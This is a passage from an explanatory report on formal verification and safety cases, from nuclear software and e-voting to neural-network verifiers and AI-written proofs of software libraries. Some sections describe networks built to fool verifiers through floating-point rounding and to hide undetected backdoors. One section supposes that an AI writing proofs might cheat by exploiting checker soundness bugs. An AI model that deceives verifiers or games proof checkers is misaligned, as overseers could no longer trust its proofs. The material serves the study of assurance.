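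People did this by hand, so it was not a machine-checked proof. The regulator was satisfied and granted a licence in 1990, but the plant had been waiting for approval, and Wassyng and colleagues call the delay "extremely costly" without giving a figure. The licence was temporary and allowed no changes to the software, because any change might have meant repeating the whole inspection. Ontario Hydro had to redesign both systems.

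Lawford and Wassyng describe the redesign in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*. Engineers wrote the requirements and the design as tables from the start, so they could check the design against the requirements, and the code against the design, in two smaller steps. They listed the changes they expected and confined each to one module. They also verified the software for ranges of constants, so that adjusting a limit within its range required no new verification. Nuclear engineers could read the tables and judge whether the requirements made sense, which few of them could have done with logical formulas.

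After the work was complete, the regulator chose a "slice" of the software that the developers couldn't have predicted and went through it with them, rather than rechecking everything. This kind of check is unlikely to find rare mistakes. If one slice in a hundred contained an error, a regulator who checked one at random would miss it 99 times out of 100. The check is a much better test of whether the team did its work, since a careless team would leave gaps in most slices.

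Wassyng and colleagues consider the new process very successful. Wassyng took part in the original verification, so this is not an outsider's judgment, but they are frank about how badly the first attempt went.

### The highest grade in security evaluation

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of smart cards, operating systems and similar products. A laboratory examines the product and a national body issues the certificate. The highest of the seven levels, EAL7, means "formally verified design and tested", according to TechTarget's *Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL)* (2014). At EAL7, the developer has to prove that the design enforces a stated security policy, but can use less formal arguments and tests to connect the design to the code.

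The evaluation covers the security functions listed in a document written for that product, so a product with a short list can reach a high level without being more secure than one rated lower. Some companies reach EAL7 only in part. Nguyen, of the smart-card maker Gemalto, reported reaching the top level for the development requirements, with proofs that small programs that had passed an earlier check would run safely on the card.

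The sec-certs database has 6,935 Common Criteria records, but only a handful of products seem ever to have reached EAL7. ProvenRun announced the EAL7 certificate for its secure operating system as a world first in embedded security.

A proof of correctness adds little to a certificate's value outside the country that issued it. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* page explains that the international agreement covers certificates only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product follows an agreed profile. Without such a profile, the other countries in the agreement need only treat the certificate as EAL2, even if the company spent years proving its design correct.

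### Swiss online voting

Swiss law made proofs compulsory for fully verifiable online voting systems. A federal ordinance required such a system to let each voter confirm that it had recorded her vote as she cast it, and to let auditors confirm that it had counted the recorded votes correctly. The auditors' check relies on *cryptographic proofs*. Unlike the proofs that people write in a proof assistant, these are long strings of numbers that the voting system produces anew at every election. An auditor's program can check them without revealing how anybody voted. There are theorems that a false result will almost never pass, but they depend on assumptions about how the system chose its numbers.

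Swiss Post offered such a system, made with the Spanish company Scytl, and promised "complete verifiability", as iTnews reported in *Crypto defect found in Swiss e-voting system*. To keep votes secret, its servers shuffled the encrypted votes before anyone decrypted them. Each server had to prove that the votes coming out were the ones that had gone in.

On March 12, 2019, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague) showed that a server could change votes and still produce a proof that passed. The shuffle proof uses *commitments*, which are numbers a server publishes to fix a choice without revealing it. The server must not be able to change that choice later.

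In a simplified version, the server seals a vote v with a random number r by publishing the remainder when v + t × r is divided by 11. Nobody is supposed to know the constant t. (The real scheme uses enormous numbers in exponents, so people can compute the seal without knowing t.) If t is 3, a server that seals vote 2 with r = 5 gets 2 + 15 = 17, which leaves remainder 6. A server that knows t can work out that vote 3 with r = 1 also gives 3 + 3 = 6, so it can open the same seal to show vote 3 instead of vote 2.

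In the Swiss Post system, an authority could know these secret constants. Lewis, Pereira and Teague published an example in which the votes 2, 2, 3 and 7 went into the shuffle, and 2, 3, 3 and 7 came out with a proof that passed verification. Two weeks later, *How not to prove your election outcome* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) described a second flaw, which let a dishonest decryption service produce a valid-looking proof of a wrong decryption. The service could have turned valid votes into nonsense without anyone noticing.

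The theorem about shuffle proofs was still true, but the system didn't meet its assumptions. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, attributes this to mistakes in implementing the cryptography and also reports failures in the check for individual voters. An attacker would have needed inside access, but the proofs were required in order to protect voters from dishonest insiders.

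Swiss Post withdrew its system from the vote in May 2019, and the government dropped its plan to make online voting a regular option. New rules came into force in July 2022. Providers must now publish their source code and documentation and pay people who report faults. The Federal Chancellery, rather than the cantons or the provider, commissions the independent examinations. Online voting is also capped at 30% of a canton's voters and 10% of the national electorate, so a flaw that gets through can affect fewer votes. Trials resumed in June 2023. The proofs are still compulsory, but officials no longer treat a passed verification as enough. (Germany's constitutional court had taken a stricter line in 2009, ruling that voters must be able to check an election without specialist knowledge.)

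### TLS 1.3

The designers of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, asked for proofs even though no regulator required them. The designers were a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force. For years, researchers had found one embarrassing attack after another on version 1.2, released in 2008, and the group had repaired the protocol after each one. *An analysis of the transport layer security protocol* describes the group's sharp change to "analysis-prior-to-deployment" for version 1.3.

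Researchers analysed the drafts as the group wrote them. In *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2017) built a mathematical model of draft 10 to try to prove that session keys stay secret and that neither side can be talking to an impostor. When they added a proposed feature that let a user log in partway through a connection, they found a potential attack in which someone could impersonate the user. They reported it to the working group while the protocol was still a draft, when such a flaw is far easier to fix than after millions of servers are running the protocol.

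The group also changed the design to make proofs easier, for example by limiting the reuse of keys between different modes. Bhargavan, one of the researchers, admits in his slides that security sometimes took priority over performance and sometimes didn't. By draft 18 there were machine-checked proofs, as well as implementations with their own proofs.

His slides also describe all modes of TLS 1.3 as provably secure, but in 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an exception. Two devices can recognize each other by a secret key they shared in advance. If each can both start and answer connections, an attacker can send a device's own messages back to it, so that it connects to itself as if it were the other device. The proofs had in effect assumed that each holder of a key only starts connections or only answers them. The flaw affects an unusual way of using the protocol and seems modest compared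 with the record of TLS 1.2.

### Judging the people instead of the machine

The sociologist John Downer thinks that regulators of very reliable technology can't really judge the technology. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) studies how the FAA certifies new aircraft designs. The FAA delegates much of the technical assessment to the manufacturers' employees. Downer argues that this is unavoidable, though critics tend to treat it as a scandal. Engineering judgment depends on knowledge that people gain by working on a design and can't fully write down, so the people best able to assess an aircraft are usually those who built it. The regulator therefore has to judge whether those people deserve trust.

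Downer goes further in his later book, *Rational Accidents*, arguing that tests and models have limits that can leave errors undetectable even in the most rigorous assessment. By this argument, airliners should be less reliable than they are. He attributes their reliability to the industry's habits, such as changing designs slowly and learning from a huge number of flights, and he doubts that the nuclear industry can do the same.

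Much of the evidence on proofs fits Downer's account. At Darlington the regulator audited one part of the software and otherwise relied on the people and their process. Aviation authorities accept published papers as evidence that a method is sound. Even deciding that an assumption is "justified" depends on somebody's engineering judgment.

But proofs also weaken part of his argument, because a regulator can check a derivation without trusting the manufacturer. With ordinary test results, it has to trust that the company chose good tests and reported them honestly. The regulator still has to trust people to get the requirements and assumptions right, which is where the 737 MAX and Swiss Post's system failed.

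### When a proof earned credit

In the cases that went well, officials and developers agreed in advance on what a proof had to show and which evidence it would replace. Darlington best shows why this matters. Nobody had settled the criteria before Ontario Hydro wrote the software, so the plant had to wait for its first licence while people worked them out. VIPER's buyers and sellers never agreed on what counted as a proof. Agreement makes it easier to predict how much credit a proof will get, but doesn't ensure that the proof deserves it. The Swiss ordinance was quite specific about the proofs it required, and the system still failed.

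The Swiss case suggests that it matters more for somebody to check every assumption against the actual system. In both that case and TLS 1.3, the derivations held up but an assumption turned out to be false. DO-333 already requires companies to justify their assumptions, but it can't guarantee that they notice all of them. The TLS researchers missed one even though they were experts and had stated their assumptions in a precise model.

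Regulators also accepted proofs only alongside other safeguards. Airbus tested the assembled software, RATP tested the final program and used a computer that detected its own faults, and Darlington had two separate shutdown systems. The 737 MAX had no second safeguard against a wrong requirement. If a regulator let a proof replace the backup system as well as the tests, a single wrong requirement could be fatal.

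Developers must also be able to repeat the proof when the system changes. Darlington's developers could not do this for the original software, so the regulator sensibly forbade changes. Airbus and Dassault saved money mainly because a tool could rerun most of the work on each new version. This condition favours machine-checked proofs over careful arguments on paper.

It is harder to say how independent the checkers must be. Airbus's own engineers wrote its proofs, and RATP had promoted the method it was judging. Both seem to have done well, but in both cases someone else could refuse the work. Airbus had to convince the authorities, and Matra had to satisfy RATP's testers. The FAA could also have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it depended heavily on Boeing to tell it what needed attention. In Switzerland, the official checks missed the flaws in the voting system, and three outside researchers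 found the first of them within weeks of getting access to the code.

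## How much confidence a proof adds to a safety case

Regulators accept proofs alongside other evidence, so someone has to judge the evidence as a whole. In many industries, the developer presents this evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A proof can be the most rigorous item in a safety case and still add little confidence, because the largest doubts are usually about things the proof doesn't cover.

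### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something like a test report, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

In a safety case for an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, the top claim might be that the pump won't give a fatal overdose. The developer divides this into smaller claims, one for each way an overdose could happen. The software could command too high a rate, the motor could stick, or a nurse could type the wrong dose. The developer keeps dividing until evidence can support each claim directly. That evidence may be a test report for the motor, and for the software a machine-checked proof that the commanded rate never exceeds a set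 limit.

The three smaller claims support the top claim only if a pump can't overdose a patient in any other way. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call such a condition a side-claim and want developers to write it down and defend it separately. They treat a proof as a calculation done outside the safety case. The case cites the result as evidence for a claim such as "source code x satisfies specification y", and needs further claims to justify trusting the method and the tools. The case also has to connect y to the patient's safety, which the proof doesn't do.

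### Why testing is not enough

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the service life of an aircraft type. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) converts this requirement into a maximum failure rate. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each of ten systems could fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible failures, so each may happen at most about once in a billion hours.

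If a system fails once in a billion hours, testers would have to run one copy for about 114,000 years, on average, to see a single failure. With 1,000 copies, they would still need 114 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli use a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Seeing one failure at that rate would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114,000 years with ten.

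They also considered two ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs during testing and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six rounds of repair. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

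Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can't establish independence at very low failure rates either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, a given pair fails together about once in 10 billion hours. If the pair actually fails together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably still show no joint failure, and the testers may conclude that the system is hundreds of times safer than it is.

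Airliners have a very good safety record, which Bloomfield and Rushby attribute to the confidence engineers have before final testing starts. Someone who knows nothing about a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing can give it only about even odds of running another 1,000. If they were already 95% confident that it had no critical faults, the same test would let them expect roughly another 10,000 hours without failure. Engineers also need to be confident at first only about a new aircraft type's first months in service, because its record then supports confidence in the next period. A proof can supply some of the confidence needed before testing.

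### The chance that software is perfect

A proof addresses whether software is correct, while safety targets limit how often it may fail. Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, connected the two by asking how likely a piece of software is to be *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. Perfection requires more than correctness, because a program that meets its specification can still fail if the specification is wrong.

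Perfect software never fails, so only imperfect software contributes to the chance of failure:

P(failure on demand) = P(imperfect) × P(failure on demand, if imperfect)

A *demand* is an occasion when the system has to act, such as an emergency in a reactor. If there is a 1% chance that the software is imperfect, and imperfect software would fail on one demand in 1,000, multiplying the two gives a one in 100,000 chance of failure on a given demand. Rushby (2010), in *What Does V&V Achieve?*, notes that assessors conventionally assume the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1. Any good reason to set it lower reduces the estimated chance of failure. A proof mainly helps with the first factor, and testing can help with the second.

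How far a proof lowers the first factor depends on what could be wrong with the proof. Rushby, drawing on personal experience, worries most that someone has formalized the requirement or an assumption wrongly, and next that the proof leaves gaps, such as between a verified algorithm and the code that runs. He worries much less about an unsound checker. He thinks that, with enough care, an assessor could put the probability of each of the first two problems at around one in 10,000 and the third at one in 100,000. He also thinks mistaken safety requirements cause most failures in safety-critical systems, but he leaves them out because they would invalidate the whole safety case and not just the proof.

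The study of verified distributed systems described earlier partly supports this ranking. Verification tools had the fewest bugs, as Rushby expected, but gaps caused more bugs than wrong specifications did.

Rushby points out that Fetzer had raised much the same concerns twenty years earlier. Rushby's approach is more useful to assessors because it lets them decide how much effort each doubt deserves for the level of risk.

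### When two systems protect each other

Littlewood worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. It was allowed to fail on up to one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so a claim that it had no faults was at least conceivable.

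With two ordinary systems, an assessor can't simply multiply the chances of failure, because an emergency that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, prove that multiplication does work if one of the two numbers is a chance of imperfection:

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p(A fails) × p(B is imperfect)

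Whether B is perfect doesn't depend on the emergency. Once the two probabilities are known, an assessor therefore learns nothing about whether B is perfect from A's failure on a particular day. The result is an upper limit because Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

The bound holds only if either system can make the reactor safe by itself and the two share almost no equipment. B must also be simple enough that it could plausibly be perfect. The hardest condition to meet is that the assessor must know the two probabilities. In practice she has only beliefs about them, and these can be linked. If A fails in testing, she may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which should also make her doubt B.

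Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C for anything that could defeat both systems. They suggest one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for A's failure and one in 100 for B's imperfection:

1/100,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 2/100,000

If better engineering reduces the last two figures to one in 10,000 each, their product falls to one in 100 million. But C doesn't change, because a better proof about B can't correct a misunderstanding that A and B share, so the total is still slightly more than one in 100,000.

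An Airbus A340 had a failure of this kind in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one the system had selected as healthier couldn't send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers' mistaken idea of what made a fuel computer healthy disabled both the main system and its backup.

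### Five per cent and a tenth of one per cent

Suppose an assessor has a 5% doubt about the specification of the infusion pump's software and a 0.1% doubt about the proof checker. (Both figures are invented.) If the doubts are independent, she can be 0.95 × 0.999 = 94.9% confident that neither is justified, which leaves a combined doubt of about 5.1%. The table shows how the combined doubt changes when she changes one or both of these figures.

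| Doubt about the specification | Doubt about the checker | Combined doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 0.0001% | 5.0% |
| 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.8% |

Halving the doubt about the specification nearly halves the total, while making the checker a thousand times better, as in the second row, barely changes the total. If an honest engineer wrote the proof, another week of work is therefore better spent on the specification than on the checker.

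The last row is closer to the situation in the summer of 2026, when AI systems were finding soundness bugs in Lean. If a capable AI system wrote the proof and had something to gain from cheating, a 0.1% doubt about a single checker could be much too low. If that doubt is 5% instead, a checker a thousand times better would cut the combined doubt from 9.8% to 5.0%, so work on verified kernels matters a lot in this case.

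If these are the only doubts, and flawed software would fail on one demand in 10,000, a combined doubt of 5.1% means that the pump's chance of failure on a given demand is 0.051 × 1/10,000, or about one in 200,000. The chance of failure is much lower than the doubt because even flawed software would handle most demands correctly.

### When doubts are linked

Doubts in a real project are rarely independent, since a team that rushes its specification may also rush its choice of tools. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses standard limits that hold however the doubts are related. The combined doubt is at least the larger of the two and at most their sum. Dependence therefore hardly matters in the worked example, where the combined doubt must lie between 5.0% and 5.1%.

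Links matter much more when two kinds of evidence support the same claim. In another of their examples, testing alone would make an assessor 95% confident in a claim, and automatic analysis of the code alone would make the assessor 90% confident. If the weaknesses of the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%. But if the analysis rules out only problems that testing had already ruled out, the doubt stays at 5%, ten times as much.

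A proof and a set of tests can easily share an error. Testers often use the formal specification to decide whether an output is right, so if the specification is wrong, a faulty program can be proved to meet it and also pass the tests. An assessor who wants tests to add confidence to a proof should ask for some that testers wrote from the original requirement without looking at the formal specification.

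### Numbers that come from judgement

Nobody has measured how often specifications like the pump's are wrong, so the 5% can only be an opinion. Littlewood and Rushby say that their figures represent assessors' beliefs, and that in 2012 nobody had experience estimating a chance of imperfection.

Formulas for combining such opinions have a poor record. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods and got implausible results from every one by altering the inventors' own examples. Simply multiplying confidences also gives a higher result when part of an argument is deleted, because there are fewer doubts to count. Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended multiplying confidences or adding doubts, but now consider these calculations suitable only in some cases, such as when each claim builds on the one before.

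High confidence targets also become harder to meet as an argument gains parts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the older calculations to a seven-part fragment of an AI safety case. They needed 99.3% confidence in every part to be 95% confident in the whole fragment, and they doubted that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about the future.

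Precise numbers can also hide a danger that people have noticed. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, engineers were seriously worried about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" differently.

An assessor should use the numbers for comparisons. She shouldn't put much weight on the figure of 5.1%, but she can rely on the advice to work on the specification first as long as the doubt about the specification is much larger than the other doubt. She shouldn't approve a pump because its calculated doubt is just under some limit.

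### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

A company usually writes a safety case to get permission to use a system, so it knows the conclusion before it starts. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticized safety cases for this reason. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and she would rather they look for ways it could be unsafe.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had failed to deal with the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* uses the term "paper exercise" for a safety case prepared without challenging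 its assumptions and doubts.

Checking the proof doesn't remove this bias. An author who is sure the pump is safe may well choose a specification that is easy to prove and describe the result as if it covered more.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept that confirmation bias is a valid concern. Their method, Assurance 2.0, requires people to record doubts, called *defeaters*, in the safety case itself. Anyone can attach a defeater to any claim or step, and the claim then counts as unsupported until someone investigates. If the doubt is justified, the developers must change the argument or the system, unless they can show that the remaining risk is negligible. If the doubt is unjustified, the reasons for rejecting it stay on record for anyone who later has the same doubt.

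In the earlier sorting example, someone could attach a defeater to the claim that the program sorts correctly: "The specification allows a program that returns nothing." The doubt is justified, so the developers would add the missing condition and redo the proof. A later reviewer could then see why the condition is there.

The method also has rules for small remaining doubts. Ten minor warnings from a code-analysis tool may be acceptable when a hundred would not be, so the developers have to count them. The developers can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it, as Leveson would prefer.

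Recording doubts makes it harder to ignore a problem that someone has raised, but it can't help with one that nobody has thought of. A company could also turn the record into a paper exercise by filling it with easy doubts, since *Assurance 2.0 (2020)*, the method's manifesto, links confidence to the number and severity of doubts resolved. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that people from outside the company help search for flaws. For a proof, they should start with the specification and the list of assumptions, where an author's optimism can do the most damage.

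In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby also say that justified confidence requires a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. A pump's designers can have that understanding, but the developers of a large AI model can't list its hazards in the same way because, as Lee and colleagues point out, they discover many of its abilities only after training it.

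## What has been proved about AI systems

Nobody has proved that a large language model is safe. People have proved narrower things: that small neural networks keep their outputs within limits, that a toy language model usually picks the largest of four numbers, and that many ordinary programs can't crash on the inputs covered by the proofs. A group of prominent researchers has a plan to extend such proofs to powerful AI systems acting in the physical world. A British funding agency has spent more than two years trying to build the tools for it.

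### Networks that advise aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its rules filled a table of about two gigabytes, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table using far less memory. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

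Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) checked ten requirements for these networks in *Reluplex*, which made ACAS Xu the field's standard example. One of their theorems is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer, the network never advises "clear of conflict". "Straight ahead" here means within about 3.4 degrees, at a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the two aircraft flying at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. At those speeds they cover the distance between them in less than a second:

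1,800 / (980 + 960) ≈ 0.93 seconds.

The theorem rules out an absurd answer in a situation where any answer probably comes too late if the aircraft are at the same height. A passenger would rather know that two aircraft won't collide. Proving that would also require modelling how the aircraft turns when it gets the advice, what the other aircraft does and how accurate the sensors are.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units that can be either at zero or active, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by trying rough bounds first. Suppose a verifier must prove that a + b never exceeds 1, where a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), and x is between −1 and 1. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so adding their upper limits gives a bound of 2. This bound is too loose because the units can't both be large at once, so the verifier splits the problem by the sign of x. When x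 is positive or zero, b is 0 and the sum is at most 1. When x is negative, a is 0 and the sum is again at most 1. This method, called *branch and bound*, works well as long as the verifier doesn't have to split too often.

### The 2026 competition

Developers of these tools compare them every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 13 tools and 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The networks vary enormously in size:

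| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | controls a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | advises aircraft | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | classifies small photos | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGG16 | classifies large photos | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values |

Even VGG16 is far smaller than a modern language model. Its size also makes the field look more advanced than it is, because some of the verification questions about it allow only one pixel of the input image to change.

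Theorems about networks that classify photos usually cover one photo at a time. In the ViT benchmark, the theorem is that the network's answer stays the same if every colour value in the photo changes by at most 1/255, which a person would hardly notice. The benchmark's networks are transformers, the type behind language models, but its designers cut them down to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify. The networks classify only about 60% of test photos correctly. No theorem of this kind defines what a stop sign looks like, though a driver who hears that a car's vision system has been "verified" would expect it to recognize stop signs.

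The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, comes from an academic group that has worked on such bounds for years. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

An AI-written verifier would raise no new worry if a kernel checked its results, but the competition doesn't ask for a proof that a kernel could check. A tool gets 10 points for reporting that a property holds, or loses 150 if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples many inputs, looks for violations near the extreme outputs, and may report that the property holds if it finds none. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox came twelfth, but its correct guesses earned the same points as proofs. The heavy penalty gives developers a good reason to be careful, so the ranking is decent evidence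 of reliability, but it is the kind of track record people use to judge an expert.

### Proofs that rounding defeats

Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the networks run on computers that round. The usual 64-bit floating-point format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1, so a computer that adds 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracts 2⁵³ gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. A network's designer can use this difference as a hidden switch that changes the network's behavior.

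In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Dániel Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks that a leading verifier wrongly reported to be robust. They also showed that an attacker could hide a backdoor in any network without the verifier detecting it. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2021) showed that verification can also fail on an ordinary trained network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, they found images that contradicted the verifier's results for such a network.

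One remedy is to round every bound outward, so that the verifier's range is sure to contain the exact answer. Attila Szász and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this isn't enough, because the deployed network doesn't compute the exact answer either. They built networks to behave differently depending on the order or precision of the arithmetic on the machine running them. These networks fooled every verifier the researchers tested.

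The competition's organizers had a milder version of the problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the rules very slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it with an input just outside the permitted range, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input must lie strictly within the range. If the output violates the property only when the judges allow an error of up to 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise and admit that borderline cases can still depend on how a particular computer runs the network.

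For an honestly trained network, rounding matters mainly in such borderline cases, and a safety margin would cover most of them. Rounding matters much more if whoever supplied the network wanted to deceive the verifier. The same was true of soundness bugs in proof assistants.

### The largest of four numbers

Researchers have also tried to shorten proofs about a network by using an understanding of how it works. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained very small, one-layer transformers to output the largest of a few numbers. In the main case there are four numbers, each with 64 possible values. The theorem gives a lower limit on the share of all possible inputs that the network answers correctly.

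There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, so a computer can try them all. Doing so is a valid proof and gives the exact accuracy. But each extra number in the input multiplies the work by 64. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces and a prompt of 1,000 pieces would have about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs.

To avoid trying every combination, the researchers worked out what the network had learned, a method called *mechanistic interpretability*. The network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. If a proof shows that larger numbers always attract enough extra attention, it doesn't have to examine every combination. One approach has to check only about 64³ = 262,144 cases. Others need even less computation, but they guarantee a lower accuracy than the network has.

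Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave better guarantees. This is encouraging because it gives researchers a way to test whether they understand a network.

The method doesn't scale well because nobody can explain part of the network. A researcher might describe a large grid of numbers in the network as a simple pattern plus leftovers that look like noise. In practice the leftovers mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up in the same direction. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are random, their sum will typically be about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 in size, but in the worst case it is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. The uncertainty from each layer carries into the next, and after a few layers the guarantee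 may be too weak to be useful. Proving that the leftovers cancel would mean examining them in detail, which is the work the explanation was supposed to avoid.

Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to a harder task in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. Their networks learned to combine any two elements of a group of 120. Using their best explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. This is real progress, but on a problem with only 14,400 possible inputs.

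Even if such proofs became easier to produce, they would guarantee only average accuracy, which isn't what people usually mean by safety. With a guarantee of 99% accuracy on the four-number task, the network could still give any answer on up to 167,772 inputs. If a language model misbehaves on one prompt in a billion, the average barely changes, but an attacker will look for that prompt.

### No crashes in 123 libraries

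Gross and Agrawal also co-authored a much larger project that proves properties of ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 22, 2026) reports on work with the start-up Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. It describes formal verification as work that used to take experts years, but this project took a few weeks.

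The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, like the ones that found the lean-zip bugs. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests on popular open-source libraries, each of which enters the library's code at a chosen point. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem covers 239 such entry points. For each one, the program finishes normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks.

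Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts them at about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The programmer Alperen Keles puts the total at a billion lines. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that could make the library write past the end of its memory.

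The proofs are about compiled programs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They also cover the library code in each program. By contrast, lean-zip's proofs assumed the Lean runtime was correct, and the worst bug was in that runtime.

The proofs still rely on substantial assumptions, including a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, a fixed amount of memory, and a program that does one thing at a time. Most servers and laptops don't have RISC-V processors, and compiling the same library for another processor produces a different program that the theorem doesn't cover. Eight days later, the security firm Zellic announced work on x86, the type of processor in most servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the firm believes is the first published proof to cover a complete Linux process running an x86 program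 of this kind.

"Does not crash" is also a weak specification. A program that exits immediately would meet it, like the sorting program that returns nothing. This is a concern only where Claude changed a library's code before proving it, because a patch could prevent a crash by breaking a feature. People already use the unchanged code and know roughly what it does. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for code that needed no changes, the specifications Claude couldn't prove, and some of the components that a reader has to trust, and has invited others to check them.

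Two other results in the project have stronger specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal account of how Python behaves. Python's usual interpreter, CPython, was not written from such an account, so the result still rests partly on testing whether the account matches CPython's behavior. According to OpenNET, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters, and the results matched in 99.95% of cases. The roughly 850 differences were known edge cases.

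This result is the closest of any proved so far to a claim that a layperson would recognize. Anyone who opens files from strangers can use the assurance that "no file under 64 megabytes can crash this part of the program." The claim is about software rather than an AI model, although AI agents increasingly run on and write software like this.

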